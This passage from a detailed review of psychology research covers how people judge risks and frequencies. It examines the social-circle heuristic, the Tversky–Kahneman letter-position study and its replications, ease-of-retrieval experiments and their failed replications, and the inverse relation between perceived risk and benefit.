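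| What participants judged | Availability by recall | Affect heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancer kills more people | 74.0 | 54.4 |
| Value of preventing one cancer death | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Which of the 41 causes kills more people | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Value of preventing one death, 41 causes | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| Which of the 41 causes carries a higher risk | 78.9 | 76.6 |

Recalled deaths predicted judgments of death tolls better than dread did, but the two heuristics were statistically indistinguishable for perceived risk and the value of preventing a death. The cancer study separates the heuristics better, because dread and recalled deaths were almost uncorrelated there (0.04). In the second study, recalled deaths correlated at 0.73 with the single dread question, so the heuristics often predicted the same choice. Dread is also only one kind of feeling, so these results may not apply to people's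 general like or dislike of a technology.

People seemed to fall back on dread when they recalled the same number of deaths among people they knew, including none, from each of two causes. In such cases, answers to the single dread question predicted 65 percent of choices about which of two causes, from the set of 41, killed more people. Adding deaths recalled from the media to the count predicted 49.5 percent, no better than chance.

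Pachur and colleagues also tested combinations of the two heuristics on these choices. A rule that uses recalled deaths first and dread only to break ties best fit the choices of about 35 percent of participants, and a rule that adds the two together best fit those of 32 percent. Using dread first best fit 17 percent, and using just one of the two, with a guess when it gave no answer, best fit 16 percent.

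### An experiment on recall and feeling

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change what people remembered and felt, which Pachur and colleagues had only measured. For each of 11 causes of death, 143 Americans had to list either two or eight people they knew who had died of it, or enter zero if they could think of nobody. Half the time, at random, they also saw an unpleasant picture, such as one of a car crash.

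When the instructions asked for eight deaths, people recalled somewhat more deaths, and their median estimate rose from 25,000 to 30,000 deaths a year. The median amount of public money they would spend to save one person rose by a quarter. The effects on estimates and spending were both small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The pictures did not significantly affect either judgment.

This is some evidence that recall influences judgments, but participants may instead have taken the request for eight deaths as a hint that the cause was common, since it suggests that a person might reasonably know eight victims. In 62.5 percent of cases they could not name anybody, whichever number they were asked for. The comparison with affect was also uneven, because the pictures hardly changed how people felt. The average rating fell only from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100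 (pleasant).

Efendić then tested whether recalling more deaths makes people feel worse, and whether feeling worse raises their estimates. A statistical analysis supported this sequence, but the 95 percent interval for the indirect effect on estimated deaths barely excluded zero (0.001 to 0.017), and Efendić treated the result as tentative. Participants always recalled deaths first, then reported their feelings, then judged the risk, so the experiment could not show whether people outside the laboratory start with a feeling and then search for examples that match it.

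### Searching one circle at a time

In the availability-by-recall model, people add up every relevant death they can remember. Pachur, Hertwig and Rieskamp (2013), in *Intuitive judgments of social statistics*, proposed that people might stop searching their memory much sooner. In their social-circle heuristic, a person first checks whether they have heard of both causes of death. If they know only one, they choose it as the more common, and if they know neither, they guess.

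If people know both causes, they search their memory for examples, starting with themselves and moving on to family, friends and then acquaintances. They count all the examples in one circle before going to the next. As soon as the two counts in a circle differ, they stop and choose the cause with the higher count, however small the difference. If the counts are equal in every circle, they guess or use some other knowledge. The first circle, the person themselves, matters for questions about habits or illnesses but never for deaths.

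Suppose someone knows the following numbers of people who died of stroke and in car accidents. The counts are invented.

| Circle | Stroke | Car accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1 | 0 |
| Friends | 0 | 1 |
| Acquaintances | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

Under availability by recall, this person compares the totals and chooses car accidents. Under the social-circle heuristic, they stop at family and choose stroke, without considering the other five deaths. Stroke is the right answer in Germany. If nobody in the family had died of either cause, they would have gone on to friends and chosen car accidents.

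Real participants seldom know enough victims for the two rules to disagree. Pachur and colleagues first compared the rules using judgments about cancer deaths from 33 students in Basel, apparently the same students as in the 2012 study. The average student knew of about four people who had died of any cancer. The two rules made the same prediction 99.5 percent of the time, so the researchers could not tell which one people used. Stopping early also barely reduced accuracy. The social-circle heuristic picked the deadlier cancer in 71.4 percent of the cases where it gave an answer, and availability by recall in 71.9 percent.

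The researchers then asked 40 students in Berlin which of two sports had more club members in Germany, a subject on which people know more examples. The social-circle heuristic accurately predicted the judgments of a substantial share of the students. These students also answered faster on questions where the heuristic implied that their search would end sooner. Response times are better evidence of a limited search than correct predictions are, but nobody has shown the same pattern for causes of death.

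Schulze, Hertwig and Pachur (2021), in *Who you know is what you know*, developed the idea into a more flexible social-circle model. Schulze, Pachur and Hertwig (2017), in *How Does Instance-Based Inference About Event Frequencies Develop?*, had already set out equations for such a model. If a person knows *a* victims of one cause and *b* victims of the other in a given circle, the evidence from that circle is

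*e* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In the example, positive values of *e* favour stroke, and *e* is 1 for family and −0.5 for acquaintances. The model adds random error to *e* and compares the result with a threshold, *d*. The person chooses stroke if the result is at least *d*, chooses car accidents if it is −*d* or lower, and otherwise searches another circle.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. After searching the family circle, the person chooses stroke about 84 percent of the time and otherwise nearly always searches further. After searching acquaintances, they choose car accidents 50 percent of the time, choose stroke 2 percent of the time, and search further the remaining 48 percent.

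The order of search can vary too. Each circle has a weight, and the chance that a person searches it next is its weight divided by the total weight of the circles they haven't yet searched. With weights of 0.5 for family, 0.3 for friends and 0.2 for acquaintances, they start with family half the time. When they do, the chance that they search friends next is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 percent. The same person with the same memories might therefore answer differently on another occasion.

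According to *The Heuristic Mind*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the 2021 model outperformed both simpler and more complex models, and children gave more weight to themselves than adults did. The 2017 study of how popular first names are was less decisive. The social-circle model best described 55 percent of the adults, and adding up all the examples best described 40 percent.

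### Unreliable counts and frequent ties

Most of this evidence is correlational, and some of the correlations could arise because causes of death that kill more people produce both more known victims and higher estimates. When Pachur and colleagues held the true death rate constant, recalled deaths still correlated with estimates at 0.48 for cancers and 0.50 for the 41 causes. In the 1978 study, by contrast, knowing a victim predicted the residuals only weakly. The measures differ, since the 1978 students did not report how many victims they knew, but the newer results don't show that first-hand knowledge caused the original American errors.

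People's reports of the deaths they know about can also be wrong. The Swiss students reported more deaths from motor vehicle accidents (1.92 each) than from all accidents together (1.59), which is impossible because the total includes motor vehicle deaths. As a group they also reported about five deaths from smallpox and six from smallpox vaccination, although Switzerland recorded none from either between 1999 and 2004. Some of these may have come from old family stories, but others were probably mistakes or guesses. In the cancer study, participants listed the deaths after choosing which cancers were deadlier, so they may have tried harder to recall victims of the cancers they had just chosen.

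Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking the acquaintances themselves. *A social network perspective on social cues for COVID risk perception* did this for infections, using acquaintances' own reports to calculate how many of each student's acquaintances had been infected. For deaths, researchers would need records or relatives' accounts, and none of the studies of lethal risks described here checked recalled deaths against either.

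A more basic limitation is that people often recall equal numbers of deaths from both causes. Availability by recall favored one cause in only 24 percent of the pairs in Hertwig and colleagues' second study and 29 percent of the pairs from the 1978 list in the Swiss study. Participants in the Swiss study were right about 75 percent of the time when they recalled more deaths from one cause, but only 61 percent of the time when the numbers were equal. They recalled almost no deaths from tornadoes or lightning among people they knew. If Americans' social circles were similar, recall could not explain why the 1978 participants thought tornadoes were so much deadlier than lightning.

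People also think that a danger kills some people even when they can recall no examples. The Swiss students recalled no deaths from syphilis, either among people they knew or from the media, but their median estimate was 12 deaths a year, when the true figure was one.

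## The letter-position study and its reexamination

Textbooks usually illustrate the availability heuristic with letters of the alphabet instead of causes of death. Researchers can count exactly how often each letter occurs, and every literate adult has seen all of them countless times. If people misjudge how often letters occur because some words come to mind more easily than others, they could well misjudge dangers they seldom meet for the same reason.

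### The 1973 experiment

In the third of their ten 1973 studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. The instructions described a count of letters in a typical text, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. Participants also estimated how many times more common each letter was in the position they chose. All five letters are more common in third position. A typical text has about twice as many words with K third as with K first.

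Of the 152 participants, 105 (69 percent) chose the first position for most of the letters. For each letter, a majority chose the first position, and the median estimate was 2 to 1 in its favor. Tversky and Kahneman also reported finding the same bias when each person judged a single letter and when different people judged the two positions, and that paying people for accuracy made no difference. They did not publish figures for these versions.

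Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people can search their memory by first letter but not easily by third. Words like "king", "kitchen" and "kettle" come to mind quickly, but "make" and "ask" don't easily come to mind as words with K in third place. People who judge how common words are by how easily they recall them will therefore think K is more common at the start. Tversky and Kahneman also cited an earlier study in which six student editors judged whether pairs of letters came from the beginnings or ends of words in their own writing. All six leaned toward beginnings, and they wrongly thought that more words began with "re" than ended with it.

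Tversky and Kahneman did not measure how easily people could think of words with these letters. Loftus, Wiksten and Abelson (1974), in *Using semantic memory to find vs create a mood*, soon measured something close to this. They asked 24 students to name, for example, an animal beginning with D or one with G as its third letter ("dog" would do for either). Students answered faster when given the first letter, and failed to answer within 30 seconds on 1.3 percent of these trials, compared with 11.7 percent of trials with the third letter. People were also faster with first letters when any word would do. This confirms that English speakers find words more easily by first letter, but the study did not ask anyone to judge frequencies, so it doesn't show that people base such judgments on this ease.

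### An unusual set of letters

Tversky and Kahneman chose their letters from a published word count, in which eight consonants were more common in third position than in first. They dropped X and Z because they are rare, and D because it fits the pattern only in three-letter words. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up an objection to this choice that the psychologists Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden had raised in 1991. The other 12 English consonants (not counting Y) are more common in first position. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in first position, and so chose it every time, would be right about 12 of the 20 consonants but wrong about all five in the experiment.

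The choice of letters was reasonable for showing that a mental shortcut causes errors, which requires cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. But Tversky and Kahneman also concluded that people are biased towards the first position. Five exceptions cannot establish that, because participants could err in only one direction. The study also cannot distinguish availability from a guess based on consonants in general, which requires no search for words.

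### Measuring availability in German

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider set of letters in German: the vowels A, E, I, O and U and the consonants B, C, F, G, L, N, R and S. They compared the first position with the second, partly because every German word has at least two letters. Of the times C appears in either position, 10.3 percent are in the first, compared with 98.9 percent for G. Four of the consonants (C, L, N and R) are more common in the second position, and three of those were also in the 1973 experiment.

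The researchers measured availability in two ways, using people who did not judge frequencies. For the recall measure, 131 students had ten seconds to write as many words as they could with a given letter in a given position. If someone wrote three words with the letter first and two with it second, the predicted estimate for first position was 3/5. For the ease-of-retrieval measure, 20 other students had to say one such word as quickly as possible. If someone took two seconds to find a word with the letter first and three seconds for one with it second, the prediction was again 3/5. Time is only a rough measure of felt effort, but it does not depend on how many words a person can list.

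German speakers also found words more easily by first letter. The predictions averaged 59.5 percent for the number of words and 63 percent for speed, and none was below 50 percent for any letter. If people judged letters by availability, they should have favoured the first position almost every time.

Sedlmeier and colleagues compared these predictions with those of two other hypotheses. Under the letter-class hypothesis, people know only that German consonants usually come first (71.6 percent of the time) and vowels usually second (72.9 percent). Under the regressed-frequencies hypothesis, as with lethal risks, people's estimates are roughly accurate but shifted toward 50 percent. The researchers took the size of this shift, 70 percent of the distance to 50 percent, from a 1953 study of letter frequencies. R comes first about 20 percent of the time, so the predicted estimate is 50 − 0.3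 × 30, or 41 percent. They shifted the other hypotheses' predictions toward 50 percent by the same proportion, which improved the fit of the availability predictions.

In the first study, 114 students in Salzburg judged eight letters each. In the second, 390 students in Munich judged one letter each, in case people use different methods for a single letter and a series. In the third, 77 Salzburg students first spent several minutes producing words with some of the letters in each position, which should have encouraged them to rely on availability. The table shows how strongly people's estimates followed each set of predictions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The letter-class hypothesis predicts the same answer for every consonant, so it has no score for lists without vowels.

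| Study by Sedlmeier and colleagues | Number of words recalled | Speed of recall | Letter class | Regressed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, vowels and consonants | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| First, consonants only | 0.24 | 0.29 | – | 0.51 |
| Second, all 13 letters | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Third, vowels and consonants | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Third, consonants only | 0.32 | 0.34 | – | 0.55 |

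Regressed frequencies fitted people's estimates best every time, though the letter-class hypothesis came close on the mixed lists. The comparison was somewhat biased against availability. Only about 20 people supplied the availability figures for each letter, writing one to four words per position on average, whereas the regressed frequencies came from a count of a large body of text. Random error in the availability figures would have weakened their match with people's estimates.

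But random error cannot explain the estimates for C, L, N and R in the second study. None of the four typical estimates was above 50 percent, so people did not show the predicted preference for the first position even on letters like those in the 1973 experiment. They also underestimated how often B, F, G and S come first, the opposite of what a bias toward the first position would produce. If Sedlmeier and colleagues had tested only C, L, N and R, they would have seen only overestimates of the first position. This supports the argument in *Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, a chapter on research methods, that psychologists should test people under conditions representative of those they usually face.

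The third study gives availability a little support. After producing words, students gave slightly higher estimates for the first position than participants in the earlier studies did, and chose it more often. But the order of the letters hardly changed, so retrieving words seems at most to have shifted judgments that people were making in some other way.

### Tests in English

In *Availability bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader remarked that the German study challenged some implications of the 1973 finding without contradicting it. The remark is fair, because Sedlmeier and colleagues changed both the language and the position. They assumed that people learn letter frequencies by sight, in which case the language should not matter. They acknowledged that English might give different results if people learn the frequencies by sound, because English spelling matches pronunciation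 less closely. Their results are good evidence against availability as a general explanation of how people judge letters, but they cannot show whether English speakers misjudge K.

Regressed frequencies also cannot explain the original result, because they preserve the true order, in which all five letters are more common in third position than in first. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested that the 1973 participants may have been unable to follow the instruction to ignore one- and two-letter words, but noted that few such words contain any of the five letters.

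Sedlmeier and colleagues describe a small English study by Peter White that kept the original positions but added five consonants that are more common in first position (F, G, J, M and Q). Participants judged all five correctly, as well as N, R and V, which are more common in third position. They misjudged only K and L.

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger replication with the original five letters. They tested students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada, along with an online sample. Of 3,088 people, 1,612 (52 percent) chose the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69 percent in 1973. The effect size of the bias fell from 0.82 to 0.09, on a common scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

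The overall bias was small and varied by letter. The published test statistics imply that about 59 percent of people chose the first position for K and 56 percent for L, but only 45 percent for N. They were almost evenly split on R and V. Carelessness probably does not explain the weak result, because people who failed an attention check showed a slightly stronger bias. If students were learning the right answer in psychology classes, the bias probably would have changed over the semester, but it did not change reliably.

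None of the simple explanations fits these answers. Availability and the letter-class hypothesis both predict that people will choose the first position for all five letters, while regressed frequencies predict the third position for all five. People may have some knowledge of each letter and also lean toward the first position because words that begin with a given letter come to mind more easily. Timing people as they search for English words could test this by showing whether K and L have an unusually large advantage in first position. None of these studies compared such times with judgments of the same English letters.

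Ebersole and colleagues reported a much larger effect, of 0.50, on a second question, which asked how many times a letter appears in first position for every ten times it appears in third. The open-science group FORRT cites this result in its replication atlas, which lists one replication of Tversky and Kahneman's paper and records it as successful. But the scoring does not match the question as Ebersole and colleagues describe it. An answer of 5 means that the letter is half as common in first position, and theSCORING formula turns it into 1 − 10/5, or −1. Negative scores should therefore favour the third position, yet the researchers interpreted the average score of −0.79 as favouring the first. Either they described the question wrongly or they misread the direction of the result. Some participants may also have treated ten as the total, writing 6 to mean six out of ten. Participants'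 choices between the two positions are therefore safer evidence, and they show only a very small bias.

People still repeat the original result without these complications. In *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*, Collins discusses Lopes's complaint that findings of human irrationality had spread as plain facts, detached from the experiments behind them. The newsletter Experimental History says that most people think more words start with R than have it in third position, because words starting with R are easier to think of. In the large replication, however, participants were evenly split on R and one other letter.

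### One task and the general heuristic

People may use the availability heuristic for some judgments and not others, so the letter studies do not refute it. In *Availability and category-frequency estimation*, Bruce, Hockley and Craik (1991) asked people to estimate how many examples of various categories had appeared on a list, and measured how many they could recall. Under some conditions, recall strongly predicted the estimates even after the researchers accounted for the true numbers.

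Such a correlation still leaves the cause uncertain because, as Lewandowsky and Smith (1983) pointed out, a third factor can produce it. For example, people who silently repeat a word may both remember it better and think it appeared more often, without basing their frequency judgment on recall. Changing how easy recall feels, as Wänke, Schwarz and Bless did in *The availability heuristic revisited* (1995), provides a more direct test.

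Judgments about letters may also be a poor guide to judgments about deaths. Readers may know letter frequencies fairly well without searching for examples, but they have more reason to rely on cases they can recall when judging deaths. Availability's failure to explain judgments about letters is therefore only weak evidence against its role in judgments about lethal risks.

The reexamination weakens the case for inferring availability from errors alone. Tversky and Kahneman saw people misjudge which position in a word a letter occupies more often, and inferred that ease of retrieval was responsible. Lichtenstein and colleagues later drew a similar inference from misjudgments of deaths from tornadoes and homicide. When Sedlmeier and colleagues measured availability, it predicted judgments about letters worse than the alternatives did. Hertwig and colleagues ran the same kind of test for lethal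 risks, and availability by recall did better.

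## Ease of recall versus number of examples recalled

People who find it easy to think of examples usually think of many, so most of the evidence for availability cannot show whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall. For lethal risks, the studies of social circles counted the deaths people remembered, whereas the popular idea is that tornadoes and murders come to mind easily.

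In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people listened to a list of men's and women's names in which the famous names were all of one sex. Most wrongly thought the list had more names of that sex. They may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or by how many names of each sex they remembered. About 59 percent of the names they remembered were famous, compared with 49 percent of the names on the list.

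In 1982 the psychologist Shelley Taylor objected that judging by number would make the heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge from what comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves suggested a process that mixes ease and number, in which a person could notice how many examples they retrieve in a few seconds and estimate how many they would retrieve in a much longer time. Ease would then be little more than a count over a short period. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed a task in which people recall more examples but find recall harder.

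### Six examples or twelve

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) asked 40 female students at a German university to describe six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. In earlier trials, most people had easily produced eight or nine examples but had found it very difficult to produce more than ten. The students believed they were helping to write role-playing scenarios for relaxation training. Afterwards they rated their own assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10, where higher scores meant more assertive.

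If people judge their assertiveness by the number of examples they recall, those who recall twelve assertive acts should rate themselves as more assertive than those who recall six. If they judge by ease of recall, those who recall twelve should rate themselves as less assertive, because it is hard to think of that many. The results supported the second prediction. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness averaged 6.3 after they described six assertive acts and 5.2 after they described twelve. With unassertive acts, the average rose from 5.2 after six to 6.2 after twelve.

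However, each group had only nine or ten students, and chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 7 percent of the time, above the 5 percent cutoff psychologists usually use for statistical significance. A second experiment, with 158 students at a teachers' college, produced a statistically significant result. On a nine-point scale, scores fell from 5.2 after six assertive examples to 4.7 after twelve, and rose from 4.7 after six unassertive examples to 5.3 after twelve. These scores also included how much the students wanted to become more assertive and how interested they were in training, so they did not measure self-image alone.

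### Whether the later examples were weaker

People who run out of good examples may finish the list with weak ones. They might then rate themselves as less assertive because the list looks unimpressive, without considering how hard it was to write.

Schwarz and colleagues tested whether the later examples were weaker by taking the last two examples from five people in each of the eight groups in the second experiment. Two judges rated them from 1 (very unassertive) to 11 (very assertive). The last two of twelve assertive examples averaged 9.8, compared with 9.4 for the last two of six. For unassertive examples, where a lower rating means a stronger example, the averages were 2.3 and 3.3. The eleventh and twelfth examples were therefore at least as strong as the fifth and sixth.

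This makes weak examples an unlikely explanation, although the check covered only 40 people. The judges rated how assertive each act was, not how typical it was of the person. A woman who once shouted down a dishonest landlord can give a strong example of assertiveness, but it is poor evidence of how she usually behaves. The judges also could not see thoughts that people did not write down. Someone searching for a twelfth assertive act may remember several times when they gave in, and Zakary Tormala and colleagues proposed in 2007 that such unrequested examples contribute to the effect.

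People asked for twelve examples might also assume that most people can supply them, and so take their own difficulty as a sign that they are less assertive than others. In the second experiment, the researchers told some students that earlier participants had found the task easy, and told others that earlier participants had found it difficult. This had no significant effect on the ratings, which Schwarz and colleagues took as evidence against this explanation. But as the explanation predicts, ratings differed clearly between six and twelve examples only among students whose own experience should have contrasted with what they were told, and the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

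### Blaming the music

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change how people interpreted the feeling of ease. They used misattribution, which means leading people to mistake the cause of a feeling. Seventy-eight female students listened to meditation music through headphones while they recalled examples. The researchers told some that the music helps people recall assertive behaviour and others that it helps people recall feeling insecure.

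A student who easily recalls six assertive acts has a reason to ignore the ease if she believes the music helped. If she believes the music brings back insecure moments, she should find the ease even more convincing. A student who struggles to recall twelve assertive acts can blame the music only if she believes it brings back insecure moments.

The table shows the average self-ratings that Schwarz and colleagues reported, on a scale from 1 to 9. A dagger marks the groups that could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music.

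| Behaviour recalled | Memories the music supposedly helps | After six examples | After twelve examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Assertive | 3.9† | 4.5 |
| Assertive | Insecure | 5.6 | 4.8† |
| Unassertive | Assertive | 3.1 | 4.0† |
| Unassertive | Insecure | 5.1† | 4.4 |

The groups without a dagger repeated the earlier pattern. Their ratings fell from 5.6 to 4.5 as the number of assertive examples increased, and rose from 3.1 to 4.4 as the number of unassertive ones did. The pattern reversed in the groups with a dagger. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people use how easy recall feels as information unless they have a reason to distrust that feeling.

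The reversal can be described more simply as a difference between students who thought the music brought back assertive memories, who rated themselves at 3.9 on average, and those who thought it brought back insecure memories, who averaged 5.0. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent because of how the researchers arranged the groups. The students may therefore have corrected for misleading memories rather than for a misleading feeling of ease. A student who thought the music had put assertive moments into her head could lower her rating without considering how easily they came. The students who had to give twelve examples also did not report significantly more difficulty than those who had to give six (6.7 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale).

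Wänke, Schwarz and Bless applied the method to judgments of frequency in *The availability heuristic revisited*. Their 28 undergraduates gave the lowest estimates when they believed something irrelevant in the setting had made recall easier, and the highest when they believed it had made recall harder. Frequency judgments are closer to the original heuristic than ratings of one's own character. However, the sample was tiny, and people who think they had help may discount the number of examples they found as well as the ease of finding them.

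In four studies, Menon and Raghubir (2003) found that ease of recall still influenced people's judgments even after they had reason to distrust it. Across the wider literature, though, giving people another explanation for their ease or difficulty generally weakened or reversed the effect.

### The replication record

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies from 142 papers that compared asking people for a few examples with asking for many. They separated conditions meant to reproduce the original effect from those meant to weaken or reverse it. When people judged the same thing they had recalled examples of, the standard conditions gave an average correlation of 0.25 between the size of the request and the judgment, in the direction that ease of recall predicts. The size of the request therefore accounted for about 6 percent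 of the variation in judgments.

Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests publication bias (studies that find an effect are more likely to be published). To correct for it, Weingarten and Hutchinson examined how the effect changed with each study's margin of error and estimated what a study with no error would find. Fitting a straight line gave a correlation of 0.10, and fitting a curve gave 0.19. They preferred the curve, the usual choice when the line's estimate is reliably above zero, and concluded that the effect was real but somewhat smaller than it looked.

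The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack challenged this conclusion in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021). He closely reproduced the two estimates but found that they depended on seven data points with fewer than ten participants each. Six of these came from a single dissertation on 198 children, which the meta-analysis had entered as several tiny studies. When he gave larger samples more weight, the line's estimate fell to 0.006 (95 percent interval −0.04 to 0.05).

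Schimmack then analysed 128 studies from published articles, and again the corrected average was close to zero. Of these studies, 83 percent had reported a significant effect, which is suspiciously high. Weingarten and Hutchinson had calculated that a typical comparison, with 25 people in each group, would detect an effect of average size only 45 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since many full experiments had more participants than a single comparison, but it is hard to explain so many significant results unless many nonsignificant ones are missing from the published record.

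Corrections based on sample size can also reduce the estimated effect too much. Researchers who expect a strong effect may reasonably recruit fewer people, so small studies could find larger effects even if nobody hid any results. Large new experiments avoid this problem, and their results count against the original finding.

According to Replication Index, a project by Yeager and colleagues repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. That replication attempt had about 1,325 participants. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also failed to replicate the study, with 661 participants. Theirs was the first preregistered replication, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

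The published test statistics imply correlations of about 0.29 and 0.21 for the first two experiments in 1991, but no larger than 0.03 and 0.05 for the two replications. Even if both small differences in the replications ran in the predicted direction, the upper ends of their 95 percent intervals would be only about 0.09 and 0.12. The replication samples were large enough to detect an effect of the size Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated, so chance is unlikely to explain both failures.

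### Whether felt ease carries the effect

Even a reliable difference in judgments between people asked for six examples and people asked for twelve would not show that ease of recall caused it. Weingarten and Hutchinson therefore examined studies that had also asked people how easy recall felt. They divided the effect into an indirect part, in which asking for fewer examples makes recall feel easier, which changes the judgment, and a direct part that ratings of ease do not explain. Both parts were about 0.11.

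Counting examples cannot explain the direct part, because people who count should give higher judgments after the larger request. Some of that part may still come from ease, since a single rating is a crude measure of a feeling. The indirect part is also uncertain. For example, assertive people may say most tasks are easy, which would link felt ease to self-rated assertiveness even if neither affected the other. When the researchers allowed for plausible amounts of both problems, the indirect part became smaller.

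*Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) illustrates why a correlation with felt ease is weak evidence that ease affects judgment. It reports two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. In the first, participants saw invented brand logos alongside pleasant and unpleasant words, recalled either one or four of the words that had appeared with each logo, and rated the logo. Recalling one word felt easier than recalling four, but the number requested did not affect how strongly the words influenced people's liking for the brands. The influence was stronger among people who found recall easier, whether they were asked for one word or four.

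People who remembered the words better may simply have found the task easier and also been more affected by the words. The first experiment was not an ideal test, though, because even people asked to recall only one word rated the task 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). Making a very difficult task slightly less difficult may not produce much sense of ease.

### Self-ratings, frequencies and risks

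The large failed replications concern assertiveness, a trait on which people probably have settled opinions. A student who has considered herself shy for years is unlikely to change her mind because she struggled to list examples of shy behavior. She may have no opinion about how often people die of botulism, so ease of recall could influence that estimate more.

Replication Index identifies 36 studies with much stronger statistical evidence than the rest. In several of them, people answered questions for which they probably had no ready answer, such as how expensive a shop was or how well they remembered a particular New Year's Eve. Schimmack suggests that ease of recall may matter more for such judgments, but wants preregistered replications before accepting any of these findings.

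Studies of courtroom judgments have had conflicting results. Sheaffer, Goldsmith and Pansky (2018) found that people who had to recall more details pointing to a suspect's guilt leaned toward judging the suspect innocent, apparently because the details were hard to retrieve. In three other studies, with between 312 and 350 people each, Groncki and colleagues found that ease of recall had no effect on how confident eyewitnesses were in their identifications.

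Weingarten and Hutchinson compared the effect of ease of recall on attitudes, including ratings of one's own traits, with its effect on other judgments, such as frequency and likelihood. They found no consistent difference in the size of the effect. This does not support the idea that ease affects frequency judgments especially strongly, but the second category was broad and also included observable behaviour.

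The evidence on frequency itself is thin. In the dissertation with 198 children, asking for a few or many examples made no significant difference to the children's frequency estimates. In another study, ease of recall no longer affected people's estimates of how often they had done something when they were motivated to be accurate. Some of the work on likelihood came from the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues. Replication Index notes that Sanna later retracted eight articles, including one on ease of retrieval that was under suspicion of fraud, and therefore treats Sanna's other results on the subject as unreliable.

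Early experiments suggested that people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind when the danger has little to do with them, and by how many examples they recall when it affects them personally. Weingarten and Hutchinson found a small tendency in the opposite direction across the later studies that varied how involved people felt. Neither pattern is reliable enough to predict how someone will judge a danger to the country as a whole.

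### Ease and judged death rates

Efendić's experiment comes closest to testing whether people judge causes of death by ease of recall or by the number of examples recalled. If participants had judged by ease, the difficulty of naming eight victims instead of two should have lowered their estimates. Their estimates rose slightly instead, as expected if people judge by number. The result does not support judgment by ease, but it is not decisive, because the request for eight victims may also have hinted that the cause was common.

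The comparison by Hertwig and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since fluency predicted judgments of risk less well than the number of remembered victims did. But they did not measure how easily people could think of someone who had died.

The warnings in the 1978 study are also hard to reconcile with the music findings. Schwarz and colleagues argued that people stop relying on ease once they can attribute it to something other than frequency. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave people such an alternative by telling them that publicity and vividness make some deaths easier to imagine, but the errors hardly changed. Perhaps ease had not caused the errors, or perhaps people cannot set ease aside so readily, as Menon and Raghubir found. If the latter is true, the music experiment is a poor guide to how people use ease.

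Ease could still contribute to the belief that tornadoes kill far more people than lightning. People thinking about tornadoes don't have to list twelve examples, and the ease of picturing a tornado may affect judgment differently from the strain of completing a list. Ingendahl and colleagues also leave open whether ease from other sources matters. To test this for causes of death, researchers could time how quickly people think of a death from each cause, count how many deaths they can recall, and see which measure better predicts the residuals.

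## The Finucane experiments on perceived risk and benefit

When people are asked how dangerous nuclear power is, they might use the affect heuristic instead of searching their memories for examples. The main evidence for this is the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments, one with a time limit and one with persuasive messages, that tested whether feelings produce this relation.

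### The inverse relation

Psychologists had puzzled over the inverse relation since the 1970s. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) examined how Americans rated the risks and benefits of activities and technologies such as pesticides and water fluoridation. They correlated the ratings and also calculated the gap between each person's two ratings of the same item, which is large when one is high and the other low. The relation was robust and linked to how much people liked or disliked each activity. The gap was smallest among people with neutral opinions, according to Sleboda and Lagerkvist's (2021) *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*.

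These results fit the affect heuristic, but they don't show that the feeling came first. Someone might dislike a pesticide because they already believe it is dangerous and does little good.

Asking the same person for both ratings could also create the pattern, if people contrast their two answers. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020) with 602 Swedes aged 19 to 35. About a third rated only the risks of 64 activities, another third rated only the benefits, and the rest rated both. The average ratings of risk and benefit correlated at −0.86 when they came from separate groups and −0.85 when they came from the same people, so contrasting answers probably does not explain the relation.

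The size of these correlations is weaker evidence about feelings than it might seem, because the activities ranged from taking ecstasy and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. Ecstasy is more dangerous than water and does most people less good. People who judged every activity accurately and without emotion would therefore also produce a strong negative correlation. Slovic and colleagues' argument that real risks and benefits tend to rise together applies to things a society tolerates for their benefits, which do not include shoplifting. Among the recreational activities on the Swedish list, the correlation was only −0.35.

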